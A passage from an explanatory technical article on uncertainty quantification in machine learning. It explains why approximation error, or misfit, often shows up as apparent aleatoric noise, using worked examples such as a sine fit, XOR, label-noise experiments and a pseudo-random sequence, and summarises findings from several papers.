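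In models that share information across the input space, the density of training inputs near a point doesn't by itself determine the estimation variance there. In the sine example, the density is the same at 0, π/2 and π, but the estimation variance rises from 0 to 0.002 to 0.009. Distant examples can even reduce the variance more than nearby ones. Suppose the true function is a line through the origin, the noise variance is 0.04, and we want a prediction at x = 0.5. The variance of the prediction is 0.04 · 0.5² divided by the sum of the squared training inputs. With 100 training examples at exactly x = 0.5, that sum is 25 and the variance is 0.0004. With 10 examples at x = 3, the sum is 90 and the variance is 0.0001. The variance is lower with the ten distant examples because a point far from the origin fixes the slope more precisely.

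Dense data limit epistemic uncertainty in the narrow sense, but sparse data don't guarantee that it is high. In ordinary least squares with fixed inputs, if k examples share the same input, the variance of the fitted value there is at most the noise variance divided by k. With the hundred examples at 0.5, the variance equals this limit. Dense data don't limit epistemic uncertainty in the broad sense, which includes approximation error. In the sine example, the misfit at π/2 would still be 0.273 with a million training points.

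### What counts as near the data

Whether an input is near the data depends on the hypothesis class. An experiment in *Density Uncertainty Layers for Reliable Uncertainty Estimation* (2023) can illustrate this. Its training inputs lie in [−4, −2] and [2, 4], and the outcome is x³ plus noise. Several methods for Bayesian neural networks gave flat or even collapsed uncertainty in the gap between these intervals. The paper treats this as a failure, and its own method is built to raise uncertainty wherever training inputs are rare.

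If we fit a cubic polynomial to n examples of the same kind of data, the variance of its prediction, in units of noise variance / n, is about 8 at x = 0 (the middle of the gap), about 11 at x = 4 (the edge of the data) and about 281 at x = 6. The inputs 0 and 6 are both 2 away from the nearest training data, and the density is zero at both. Yet the variance is 34 times as high at 6, because data on both sides of the gap constrain the cubic at 0, but there are no data beyond 4 to constrain it at 6.

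The paper's criticism still holds for neural networks, which can represent many functions that fit both clusters but differ in the gap between them. If an analyst knows that the curve is a cubic, however, little uncertainty remains about its shape in the gap.

Classification works the same way, as Hüllermeier and Waegeman's rectangle example showed. In another of their examples, every straight boundary consistent with the training data puts a new point in the positive class, but some consistent quadratic boundaries do not. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that a linear model's certainty of this kind can extend into regions with little training data, and suggests adjusting the uncertainty afterwards to show low confidence there. That seems sensible when the straight boundary was chosen for convenience, but it discards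 information when there are good reasons to believe the boundary is straight.

An example in *JUCAL* shows that uncertainty can reasonably be low far from the training data. The data record whether electronic components fail at temperatures between 10 and 120°C, and all those above 100°C fail. A component at 500°C is far from the data, but anyone would expect it to fail. Direction matters as well as distance, so an input equally far away in a direction unrelated to the trend should usually get more uncertainty.

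But a model may extend a trend without such knowledge. *JUCAL* notes that common neural networks tend to do this, so their predicted probabilities approach 0 or 1 far from the training data. This gives the right answer for the hot component. For an unfamiliar input where no physics supports the trend, the certainty comes only from how the network extrapolates.

### Distance in a learned feature space

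For images, the distance between raw inputs is not a very good measure of how similar their content is. Moving a cat a few pixels to the side changes many pixel values but not what the picture shows. Methods that estimate uncertainty from distance therefore often use the network's features, the numbers it computes in its last layers before the output. But training shapes those features to separate the training classes, so they may not capture other differences between images.

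Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks and then gave it pictures of dogs. They measured how far each picture's features were from those of the nearest training class, allowing for the spread of the features. A useful distance measure would give larger values for dogs than for new pictures of the training classes. This one did in about 54% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The network could tell cats from vehicles without using features that distinguish cats from dogs, so the two animals' features largely overlapped.

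*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) describes the extreme case, feature collapse, in which the network maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same features. Any measure based only on the features must assign both the same uncertainty. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (2021) tries to prevent this by limiting how much the network can shrink or stretch distances between inputs. If the limits were 0.5 and 2, for example, two inputs 1 apart would have features between 0.5 and 2 apart. This prevents collapse, but it ties distances between features to distances between inputs, so the result still depends on whether input distance is meaningful.

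Li and colleagues also found a problem other than collapse in networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Keeping only the feature directions that best separated the familiar pictures from a particular unfamiliar set improved detection by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that helped with one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others. No single notion of distance worked for all the sets, and in practice nobody knows beforehand which unfamiliar inputs will appear.

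Better features would not solve the problem at π/2 in the sine example either. Training data surrounds that input, so any sensible distance from the data is small, but the prediction is still off by 0.52.

### Why the sources often peak together

In practice, different sources of uncertainty are often high in the same regions, partly because noise makes learning harder. In the model with bins, the variance of a prediction is the noise variance divided by the number of examples, so a noisy region also has high epistemic uncertainty unless it has enough extra data to compensate. *JUCAL* lists lower noise as a way to reduce both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, although with a very large dataset there is little epistemic uncertainty left to reduce.

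Approximation error also tends to collect where data are sparse. Training minimises the average loss, so a model that cannot fit everything gives up accuracy where there are few examples. Suppose the curve and model class in the sine example stayed the same, but 90% of the inputs fell in [−1, 1] and the other 10% were spread evenly over the rest of [−π, π]. The best slope would rise from 0.304 to 0.526, because the curve is steeper in the middle. The squared misfit would fall from 0.29 to 0.10 at x = 1 and triple from 0.91 to 2.73 at π. More data in the same proportions would leave the misfit at π unchanged, though an analyst could easily attribute the large errors there to a lack of data.

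Jiménez and colleagues use a one-dimensional example that seems designed to separate the sources of uncertainty. The true function is sin(1/(5(x + 0.16)³)) for x between 0 and 1, and the noise variance is x⁴. Below x = 0.4, the function goes through about seven and a half waves with almost no noise. Above 0.4, it falls smoothly while the noise grows. Their input distribution puts only about 18% of the examples in the left-hand 40% of the range, so the region where the function is hardest to fit also has sparser data.

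Jiménez and colleagues trained a deep ensemble on this problem. On the left, its predictions were clearly wrong, but the networks agreed with each other, so the estimate of epistemic uncertainty stayed low and the estimate of noise was too high. They attribute the error to regularisation rather than the hypothesis class, which would make it estimation bias. But it occurs where one would expect approximation error, and the two would be hard to tell apart from the predictions alone.

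Estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty can both be high in a region where only one of them should be. *JUCAL* points out that a model with little data in a region usually can't determine how noisy the region is. If it averages over the possible noise levels, it can report high aleatoric uncertainty even if the outcomes there are not random at all. An influential earlier result in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) was different. Image models tested on datasets unlike their training data showed considerably higher epistemic uncertainty, but roughly the same aleatoric uncertainty. But those figures are averages over all the pixels in a dataset, so the aleatoric estimates could still be much too high at some inputs and much too low at others.

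Nodet and George tried to separate noisy regions from sparse ones by comparing two estimates of a prediction's variance. The first assumes the same noise everywhere, while the second uses the size of the model's errors on individual training examples. In California housing data, the first estimate was relatively high in areas with few districts, and the second was relatively high in dense areas where house values varied widely.

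They then ran a test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, by giving random labels to one group of digits and removing another group from the training data. The ratio of the second estimate to the first ranked digits from the noisy group above other digits in 97% of comparisons. The first estimate alone did so in 84%, even though it does not account for noise that varies between inputs, so the two kinds of uncertainty still overlapped considerably. Errors on training examples are also large wherever the model fits badly, so a bend that the network could not fit would raise the ratio just as random labels do.

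## Why does a poor fit look like noise to the model?

Nodet and George's ratio rises both when labels are random and when the model fits poorly, because it relies on the model's errors on training examples. Most estimates of aleatoric uncertainty rely on the same errors. An outcome may lie far from the prediction because the outcome is random or because the prediction is wrong, and the size of a single error is not enough to tell which.

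### Learning a noise variance

Many regression networks have two outputs for each input, a mean μ(x) and a noise variance s(x). The usual training loss is

(y − μ(x))² / (2s(x)) + ½ ln s(x),

which is the log loss of a normal distribution, apart from a constant. A larger s makes errors cheaper through the first term but costs more through the second.

To see where the balance lies, hold the mean fixed and let s be a single number. Setting the derivative of the average loss with respect to s to zero gives

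s = E[(y − μ(x))²],

so the learned variance is just the mean squared error. That error splits into noise and misfit, as it did when we split the risk, so

learned variance = noise variance + average squared misfit.

*One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) derives this result and concludes that the standard method "highly overestimates" aleatoric uncertainty. In the sine example, the learned variance is 0.040 (noise) + 0.196 (misfit) = 0.236, so misfit makes up 83% of it, even with unlimited data.

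The identity also appears in print in a misleading form. Jiménez and colleagues write in their main text that the learned variance equals the expected value of (y − μ(x))² plus the noise variance. They take this formula from Zhang and colleagues, where it is correct because y is the outcome without its noise. But Jiménez and colleagues use y for the observed outcome, whose squared distance from the prediction already includes the noise, so the formula counts the noise twice. It would give 0.276 in the sine example, and 0.08 for a perfect model when the true noise variance is 0.04. Their appendix has the correct form.

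If s can vary with x, the same argument applies at each input. With the earlier best line, the learned variance would be 0.313 at x = π/2, 0.952 at x = π and 0.040 at x = 2.35, where the line crosses the curve. The true noise variance is 0.040 at all three inputs.

Training the mean and the variance together makes the fit worse. The first term of the loss divides each squared error by s(x), so inputs with a high learned variance count for less when the model fits the mean. In the sine example, a line trained jointly with a fully flexible variance would have a slope of about 0.47 instead of 0.304. It would follow the curve more closely in the middle of the range but fit the ends much worse. The average squared misfit would rise from 0.196 to about 0.29, and the learned variance at π would be about 2.2. Zhang and colleagues mention two earlier papers that found worse predictions under joint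 training and attributed them to the loss favouring examples the model already predicts well.

The derivation treats the mean as fixed in advance. When the same data determine both the mean and the variance, a flexible model can fit part of the noise, which lowers the variance estimate. For example, a correct linear model with 10 coefficients, fitted to 100 examples, has an average squared training error 10% below the noise variance. So a noise estimate can be too high because of misfit, too low because of overfitting, or about right because the two errors cancel.

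### Why the model cannot tell them apart

Repeated measurements at one input would separate noise from misfit. Ten measurements at π/2 would scatter around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2 because of noise, and almost certainly all of them would lie above the line's prediction of 0.477 because of misfit. But when inputs are continuous, nearly every x occurs only once in the training data. Separating noise from misfit in a single error then requires an assumption about how f* behaves between inputs, and the assumption built into the model is that f* belongs to its hypothesis class. *Delay-SDE-net* (Eggen and Midtfjord, 2023) makes the same point about its own time-series networks: a model has no information about whether its class contains the true function, so the effect of a poor class often gets mixed with random noise.

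Zhang and colleagues try to separate misfit from noise by using the fact that noise averages to zero. Their method estimates a noise value for each training example and forces these values to have a mean of zero. If every prediction were 0.3 too low, the standard method would add 0.09 to its estimate of the noise variance, and theirs would not. They show that their estimate is still too high by the variance of the misfit across inputs. In the sine example, their method would remove none of the misfit from the estimate, because the line is too low at some inputs and too high at others, and the misfit averages to zero over the range. Forcing a mean of zero within short segments of the range would remove more, since the misfit keeps the same sign across most of them.

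The total uncertainty is often reasonable even when its split into types is wrong. In the sine example, if the noise is normally distributed, a 95% interval built from the line and the single variance of 0.236 contains about 97% of outcomes overall. Treating the misfit as noise therefore does little harm if only the average error rate matters. But at π, the interval misses about half of the outcomes.

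### Maximal entropy without any randomness

The XOR problem is the clearest case in classification. Two inputs each take the value −1 or +1, and all four combinations are equally common. The label is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The inputs determine the label exactly, so the aleatoric uncertainty is zero.

Logistic regression computes a score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + c, called the logit, and converts it to a probability. On this problem, it has the lowest loss when all three parameters are zero and it predicts 50% everywhere. At that setting, the derivative of the loss with respect to w₁ is the average of (0.5 − y)x₁. The four combinations contribute 0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and −0.5, which sum to zero. The derivatives with respect to w₂ and c are also zero. Because the log loss is convex, a point where all the derivatives are zero is the global minimum.

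A straight line can put three of the four combinations on the correct side, but because the logit is linear, the combination on the wrong side gets the most confident prediction. For example, if the three correct combinations have logits of −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, the fourth must have a logit of 1.5 in the wrong direction. The average loss is then 0.781, compared with 0.693 for predicting 50% everywhere.

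An entropy of 0.693 is the maximum for two classes. The model would make the same predictions if the labels were fair coin tosses, so the two datasets can't be told apart from its output. An ensemble would not help, because the loss has a single minimum and every member would converge on the same parameters. Gal's formula would then give zero disagreement and assign all 0.693 to aleatoric uncertainty. Adding the product x₁x₂ as an input would bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

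XOR is an extreme case of a general rule. Let s be the logit at some input and q the predicted probability of label 1. The log loss on an example is ln(1 + eˢ) − ys, and the entropy of the prediction is ln(1 + eˢ) − qs. On average, the two differ by the mean of (q − y)s. For the best-in-class predictor that mean is zero, because otherwise multiplying every logit by a constant slightly above or below 1 would lower the loss. Therefore

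average entropy of the predictions = entropy of the true labels + approximation error.

This is the counterpart of the formula for the learned variance. It holds for any class that allows such rescaling, including neural networks with unrestricted last-layer weights.

The rule applies to averages, and individual predictions can deviate from it in either direction. In the clinic example, the logistic regression makes confident but wrong predictions for the patients under the top of the arch. Since its average entropy must still exceed the true average, its predictions for other patients must be much too uncertain.

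### Why Bayesian methods do not escape

A Bayesian method starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the functions in the class. It obtains the posterior by reweighting the prior according to how well each function predicts the data. The spread of predictions across the posterior serves as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty, but a bad fit does not necessarily leave this spread wide.

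The reweighting only compares functions in the class with each other. In the sine example, with the noise variance set to 0.236, a line with slope 0.404 has an average log loss 0.07 higher per example than the best line. The likelihood ratio in favour of the best line is typically about 1,000 to 1 after 100 examples and about a million to 1 after 200. Both lines are far from the sine curve, but the prior gave the curve zero probability, so reweighting cannot increase it.

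*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* proves that, under broad conditions, if the true distribution lies outside the model, the posterior concentrates near the distributions in the model with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which are the best-in-class predictors under log loss. At π, the posterior standard deviation of the line's prediction is about 0.084 with 100 examples and 0.0084 with 10,000, but the prediction is off by 0.955 in both cases. As data accumulate, the reported epistemic uncertainty goes to zero and the misfit stays in the noise variance.

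The posterior can also understate the uncertainty about the best line. When the class contains the truth, the Bernstein–von Mises theorem guarantees that the posterior for a regular model approaches a normal distribution whose spread matches how much the estimate varies between datasets. Kleijn and van der Vaart show in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification* that a misspecified model still has a roughly normal posterior, but its credible sets (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals) are not valid confidence sets. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, extends the theory for both well-specified and misspecified models to less smooth ones, as long as the log-likelihood is concave in the parameters and the prior is log-concave.

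In the sine example with 100 points, the fitted slope has a variance of 0.0009 across datasets, and the posterior variance is 0.0007. A 95% credible interval then contains the best slope about 92% of the time. If the analyst fixed the noise variance at its true value of 0.04, the posterior variance would drop to 0.00012, and the interval would contain the best slope only about 53% of the time. Counting the misfit as noise misidentifies the source of the error, but it makes the posterior better calibrated.

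Bayes' rule works correctly here. If the prior also covered curves, the posterior would quickly shift weight to them. But the posterior cannot show that something is missing from the prior.

### A correct mean and a car between two lanes

A model can be misspecified even if its network can represent any function. *Uncertainty estimation under model misspecification in neural network regression* (Cervera, Dätwyler and colleagues, 2021) studies cases where the outcome has two likely values, such as the steering angle where a lane splits in two. Training with squared error amounts to assuming that outcomes follow a normal distribution with constant variance, and widening the network doesn't change that assumption.

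Suppose half of the drivers steer 30 degrees left and half steer 30 degrees right, each with a standard deviation of 2 degrees. The best-fitting normal distribution has a mean of 0 and a variance of 904. These match the true mean and variance, but a car that follows the mean drives between the lanes. The true distribution has an entropy of about 2.8 and the normal distribution has an entropy of about 4.8, so using a normal distribution adds about 2.0 of apparent randomness. As with classifiers, this difference equals the approximation error under log loss.

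Cervera and colleagues compared three types of model on a one-dimensional problem of this kind. A normal distribution with a fixed variance got the mean right, but practitioners often choose that variance arbitrarily, so its predictions can look far too certain. A poor fit shows up as noise only if the model learns its noise level, as a normal distribution with a learned variance does. That model matched the true variance, but its mean still lay between the two likely outcomes. A normalising flow, a type of network that can represent distributions of almost any shape, captured both outcomes.

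Cervera and colleagues also trained a Bayesian network with a fixed variance. Its epistemic uncertainty vanished within the range of the training data, as the theory predicts, because the data had determined the mean. They warn that this can give the false impression that the model has captured the outcomes accurately, which can lead to bad decisions. They consider classification safer because a classifier's standard output layer can represent any set of class probabilities. This prevents misspecification of the outcome's distribution at a single input, but a classifier may still be unable to vary its probabilities correctly across inputs, as in the XOR problem.

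### A deep ensemble on a curve with almost no noise

The sine and XOR examples use models that are obviously too simple, but the same thing happened to the deep ensembles that Jiménez and colleagues trained on their curve with fast waves on the left and a smooth, noisy stretch on the right. Each ensemble had ten networks, and each network had four hidden layers of 100 units and two outputs, for the mean and the noise variance. The training sets had 50, 100 and 500 examples.

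On the left, the estimated noise was too high at all three sizes. More data improved the noise estimates on the right and made the networks agree more closely everywhere, including where they were wrong. Jiménez and colleagues suggest that the data points on the left lie roughly symmetrically around the prediction, so they resemble scatter. A rough calculation supports this. The curve swings between −1 and 1, so a network that predicted 0 across several waves would have a mean squared error of about 0.5, which is about 300 times the true noise variance of 0.0016 at x = 0.2.

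| Deep ensemble, average over test inputs | 100 examples | 500 examples |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between networks | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Bias of the prediction | 0.147 | 0.100 |
| Distance between estimated and true noise | 0.235 | 0.122 |

The bias is the difference between the true curve and the average prediction of models retrained on fresh datasets. It is in the units of the outcome, while the variance is in squared units, so the first two rows are not directly comparable. Squaring the bias gives about 0.022 and 0.010, which is still about three times the variance between networks.

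Seven other methods had similar trouble, and those with low epistemic estimates all overestimated the noise on the left. The Laplace approximation and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, two ways of approximating a Bayesian posterior, gave much higher epistemic uncertainty with 100 examples. But their noise estimates were even further off, and Jiménez and colleagues attribute the high epistemic uncertainty to the two methods failing to learn the curve at all.

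The experiment doesn't show that the error would remain with unlimited data. With 500 examples, only about 90 fall on the left, or about 12 per wave. Networks of this size can probably represent the curve, so the error may come from regularisation, as Jiménez and colleagues think, or from stopping training too soon. The learned variance absorbs the gap between the prediction and f*, whatever its cause.

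They repeated the test on 1.2 million New York taxi trips, predicting the logarithm of each trip's duration. The true noise in this data is unknown, so they used the variance learned by networks trained on all the trips as a stand-in and compared it with estimates from models trained on 1% of the trips. The noise estimates were further from the stand-in where the models' predictions were worse.

On average, however, the deep ensemble's noise variance was very close to the stand-in, at 0.1222 compared with about 0.1218. Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network, was about 5% too high, the Laplace approximation was 44% too high, and an ensemble trained on resampled data was about 7% too low. The deep ensemble's small error is encouraging, but the stand-in is itself a learned variance, so any misfit that remains after training on all the trips is in both figures and cancels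 out. The test can therefore detect only misfit that more data would remove.

### Capacity can remove apparent noise

The experiments by Alamri and colleagues avoid this problem because they chose the true probabilities themselves. Their two inputs follow standard normal distributions, and the logit of the true probability is

3 sin(2x₁) + 2x₂ − ½x₁x₂.

When x₂ is zero, the probability of label 1 is 5% at x₁ = −0.79, 95% at x₁ = 0.79, and 5% at x₁ = 2.36. Logistic regression can only raise or lower the probability steadily along x₁, so it cannot fit this rise and fall.

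In their first experiment, they trained an unregularised logistic regression and a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units on growing amounts of data. They repeated each setting 100 times with new data, and measured how far the predictions were from the true probabilities and how much the entropies of the two differed. For the neural network, they took the best of five random starts each time to keep optimisation error small.

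With few examples, the network's predictions had too little entropy. As data accumulated, the predictions converged on the true probabilities and their entropy rose to the correct level. The entropy of the logistic regression settled above the true level because, under the rule for classifiers, the entropy of the best logistic regression exceeds the true entropy by exactly that model's approximation error.

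The second experiment varied the width of both hidden layers from 1 to 64 units, again with 100 repeats. With 20,000 examples, networks of width 1 and 2 had too much entropy. The excess disappeared as the networks became wider, although an analyst who saw that more data did not reduce it would classify it as aleatoric. Alamri and colleagues conclude that the added capacity removed what looked like aleatoric uncertainty.

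With only 200 examples, widening the networks kept lowering their entropy until it was below the true level. On one such dataset, the network of width 2 was too uncertain and the network of width 64 too certain, though both were equally far from the truth. Low entropy is therefore no evidence of a good fit. Even the correct entropy doesn't guarantee one, since a forecaster who gives rain a 30% chance when the true chance is 70% has exactly the right entropy.

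The problem in these experiments has two inputs and a known answer, and a moderately wide network solves it. *JUCAL* accepts that ensembles of overly restricted models count approximation error as aleatoric uncertainty, but argues that this inconsistency disappears once the models are expressive enough. The second experiment is consistent with that argument when there are 20,000 examples. With 200 examples, the extra capacity changed the noise estimate but did not make it correct.

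### The cost of calling an error irreducible

*A view on model misspecification in uncertainty quantification* (2022) argues that misspecification deserves more attention because it may make both the aleatoric and the epistemic estimates unreliable. Unreliable estimates do harm when people base decisions on them. *JUCAL* suggests that practitioners could use the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to judge whether more training data or more features would help before paying for either. The paper examines six text-classification datasets and predicts little benefit from more examples where the estimated uncertainty is mostly aleatoric. It also cautions that the estimates are noisy and hard to compare between datasets.

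In the sine example, such a split would put the noise variance at 0.236 and the epistemic uncertainty at a few thousandths. An analyst would correctly conclude that more data is nearly useless. If they then bought a better sensor that halved the standard deviation of the sensor noise, the estimated noise variance would fall to 0.206 rather than the 0.059 they might expect, because the sensor contributed only 0.040 of the original 0.236.

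An automated system can make the same mistake if it abstains only when its estimated epistemic uncertainty is high. The plausible lines disagree most at the ends of the range, but even at π their predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.084, so the system could answer there and be off by almost 1. Jiménez and colleagues advise users in safety-critical settings to treat epistemic estimates as lower bounds on the reducible uncertainty.

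But the most likely response to a large aleatoric estimate is to do nothing. Aleatoric uncertainty is called irreducible, so the user assumes the remaining error is noise in the data and sees no reason to try another model. The analyst with the sine data would never try the x³ term that removes most of the error.

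## When can label noise stand in for aleatoric or approximation uncertainty?

Researchers need data with a known amount of noise to test whether a method can separate noise from misfit. Kapoor, Maddox and colleagues (2022) note in *On Uncertainty, Tempering, and Data Augmentation in Bayesian Classification* that popular image benchmarks such as CIFAR, which contains small photographs sorted into 10 or 100 classes, have essentially no aleatoric uncertainty. Experimenters therefore add label noise by replacing some of the training labels with wrong ones, usually at random.

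Label noise can also represent approximation error, at least in theory. If a model cannot fit the true function, the examples it gets wrong resemble mislabeled examples. This is a problem for the experiments, because a method that responds correctly to added label noise may respond in the same way to a poor fit.

### How much uncertainty relabelling adds

Suppose every image clearly belongs to one of K classes. An experimenter picks a share α of the training labels and redraws each of them uniformly from all K classes. Since a redraw sometimes returns the original label, that label keeps a probability of

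1 − α + α/K,

and every other class gets α/K. With 10 classes and 20% of the labels redrawn, the original label has a probability of 0.82 and each of the other nine has 0.02. The entropy is

−0.82 ln 0.82 − 9 · 0.02 ln 0.02 ≈ 0.163 + 0.704 = 0.867

nats, the unit of entropy when the logarithm is natural. It was zero before the relabelling, and the maximum for 10 classes is 2.303.

The percentage of changed labels does not determine the entropy, because it also matters where the labels go.

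| What happens to 20% of the labels (10 classes) | Probability of the original label | Entropy in nats |
|---|---|---|
| Redrawn from all ten classes | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Moved to one of the other nine at random | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Moved to one fixed partner class | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Noise can also vary across the input space. In *A Simple Probabilistic Method for Deep Classification under Input-Dependent Label Noise*, Collier, Mustafa and colleagues (2020) left the labels of four CIFAR-10 classes alone and flipped those of the other six at rates from 10% to 60%. This is a harder test than uniform relabelling because a method has to raise its uncertainty estimates specifically for the classes with noisy labels. Under uniform relabelling, the noise level is the same for every image, so a method can do well by raising all its estimates by the same amount.

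### What the estimates did

In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) randomly changed between 1% and 75% of the labels in a synthetic problem with two input features and four classes. They trained a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) and an ensemble of ten small neural networks, and used Gal's formula to split the uncertainty into aleatoric and epistemic parts. The aleatoric estimate rose with the noise for both ensembles. The epistemic estimate rose slightly for the forest and stayed very low for the networks.

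The forest's aleatoric estimate was too low at 75% label noise, where it remained moderate. If the experimenter redraws three quarters of the labels from all four classes, the entropy is at least 94% of its maximum, and if every changed label moves to a different class, the labels carry no information. The depth of the trees may explain the shortfall. A tree of depth ten can have 1,024 leaves, with about six of the 6,000 training examples in each, and the labels of six examples are often less mixed than the distribution they come from.

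Wimmer and colleagues lowered the resolution of images instead of changing their labels. When they shrank handwritten digits to 5% of their original resolution, the aleatoric estimate of a deep ensemble rose from 0.005 to 0.76 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the epistemic estimate rose only from 0.003 to 0.006. Lowering the resolution is probably more realistic than changing labels, because it has the largest effect on digits that resemble each other.

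In *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification via Risk Decompositions for Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, Kotelevskii and Panov (2024) randomly swapped labels within fixed pairs of classes, three pairs in CIFAR-10 and ten in CIFAR-100. They measured how often an uncertainty estimate was higher for an image that the ensemble misclassified than for one it classified correctly, which would happen 50% of the time by chance. They did not report how much the label noise raised the estimates.

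| Training data | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 with swapped labels | 81.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.5% | 82.9% |
| CIFAR-100 with swapped labels | 82.6% | 72.3% |

On clean CIFAR-10, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates were equally good at finding errors. With swapped labels, the aleatoric estimate was clearly better, as it should be if it responds to the classes with noisy labels. But the epistemic estimate was still far better than guessing, so the two still overlapped.

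Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, redrew between 10% and 50% of the training labels in CIFAR-10 and in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and kept the test labels clean. For each noise level, they divided the percentage change in the epistemic estimate by the percentage change in the aleatoric estimate, so a ratio of zero means perfect separation. The results depended on the type of Bayesian network. For low-rank networks, in which each weight matrix is the product of two narrower ones, the ratio stayed within 0.04 of zero when they trained the whole network from scratch, so a doubling of the aleatoric estimate came with a change of at most 4% in the epistemic one. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio averaged 0.11 for full-rank networks, which lack this restriction, and 0.10 for networks with Monte Carlo dropout. When Toure and Stephens froze a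 pretrained network and trained only a low-rank final layer on CIFAR-10, the ratio was between 0.74 and 1.83. With a full-rank final layer on the same frozen network, it was between 0.03 and 0.33.

They attribute the jump for low-rank networks to the training method, because the frozen features were never optimised to give sensible variances. But the architectures also differed, since the network they trained from scratch was small, with three convolutional layers. On CIFAR-100 the low-rank final layer had ratios between 0.05 and 0.37, so freezing does not always have such a large effect. The ratio can also make a small leak look large. With half of the CIFAR-10 labels redrawn, the epistemic estimate of the frozen network with a low-rank final layer was ten times its starting value but still only 0.047 nats, compared with an entropy of 1.68 nats for the noise itself.

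Franzen, Winklmayr and colleagues (2024) obtained similar results in *Arctique* when they randomly switched the class labels of individual cells in synthetic images of colon tissue. Total uncertainty rose with the noise for all the methods they tried, and for methods that could split it into components, most of it was estimated to be aleatoric.

Most of these estimates therefore respond to random label noise in roughly the right way. However, aleatoric estimates also rise when a model fits poorly, because the learned variance includes the error from the poor fit. To show that an estimate responds only to noise, an experimenter would have to worsen the fit without adding noise and check that the estimate does not change.

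### Misfit as a pattern of flipped labels

In a problem with two classes and no randomness, let h* be the function in the model class with the fewest errors. The real data are identical to the data we would get if h* were the truth and someone had flipped the label of every input on which h* is wrong. A learner restricted to the model class therefore cannot tell which description is correct. The share of flipped labels equals the error rate of h*.

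Agnostic learning, which Kearns, Schapire and Sellie set out in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning* in the early 1990s, builds on this equivalence. It assumes almost nothing about where the labels come from and only asks the learner to do nearly as well as h*. The guarantees do not depend on why h* makes errors. For a class of N functions and n training examples, a standard bound says that with probability at least 1 − δ, the function with the fewest training errors has a true error rate of at most

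R(h*) + 2 √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) ).

With 1,001 functions, 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.046. If h* is wrong on 30% of inputs, the learner is wrong on at most 34.6%, whether the 30% comes from noise, misfit or both.

To see what the equivalence covers, let x be uniform on [0, 1], and let the label be 1 if x lies between 0.3 and 0.7 and 0 otherwise. The model has a single threshold t and predicts 1 for every x above it. For t up to 0.3, the error rate is 0.6 − t. Between 0.3 and 0.7 it is t, and above 0.7 it is 1.4 − t, which is at least 0.4. The best threshold is therefore 0.3, which misclassifies only the 30% of inputs above 0.7.

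In another problem, the true label switches from 0 to 1 at x = 0.3 and stays there, but every label has a 30% chance of being flipped. The best threshold is again 0.3, and its error rate is again 30%. An analyst who sees only these two numbers cannot tell the two problems apart.

They do differ at other thresholds. At t = 0.5, the error rate is 50% in the problem with misfit and 38% in the problem with noise. Random flips bring the error rates of good and bad thresholds closer together, because some labels flip to match a bad threshold's wrong predictions. The best threshold is therefore harder to find when the errors are noise, even though it is equally good in both problems.

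The description extends to data with both noise and misfit. Suppose the label at x differs from the most probable label with probability η(x), which is less than one half. If h* predicts the most probable label at x, the apparent flip rate there is η(x). If h* predicts the other label, the apparent flip rate is 1 − η(x), which is more than one half. In the example with misfit, the apparent flip rate is 0 for x below 0.7 and 1 for x above it. Uniform random noise has the same flip rate everywhere, so it can match the average rate but not how the rate varies with x.

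With only a few examples, whether to attribute an apparent error to label noise or to a poor fit depends on prior beliefs. Kapoor and colleagues illustrate this with one set of labelled points and two possible boundaries. An analyst who knows that some labels are wrong should choose the boundary that leaves the suspicious points on the wrong side, while one who knows that every label is right should choose the boundary that classifies all the points correctly. In regression, the analyst can express such a belief by setting the noise variance, but a standard Bayesian classifier has no equivalent setting. People therefore use the same model in both situations, and it will do badly in at least one.

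### A sequence that only looks random

The misfit in the threshold example is easy to see because it fills one region. *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier, 2022) gives the task of predicting the next number in a list of 36 that begins 116, 304, 194, 341, 224 and ends with 156. The numbers look random, but each is the remainder when 237 times the previous number is divided by 971. For example, 116 × 237 = 27,492, which is 28 × 971 + 304. The same rule gives 74 as the number after 156.

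This rule produces every whole number from 1 to 970 once before it repeats. A forecaster who knows only how often each number occurs therefore faces an entropy of 6.88 nats, the largest possible for 970 outcomes. The true entropy given the previous number is zero, because that number determines the next one.

The next number, plotted against the previous one, forms a sawtooth with 237 teeth, each about four whole numbers wide. A straight line or a smooth curve would miss nearly every point, sometimes too high and sometimes too low, with errors scattered over the whole range. So if the true function varies fast enough, the misfit does not collect in one place and looks like noise even on a map of the errors.

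The problem would be easy with a better hypothesis class. Someone who knew the form of the rule and the 971 could work out the 237 from the first two numbers in the list. Hüllermeier uses the sequence to ask whether a process is completely random or only very complicated. If the model class doesn't include the rule, it may be impossible to tell from the data alone.

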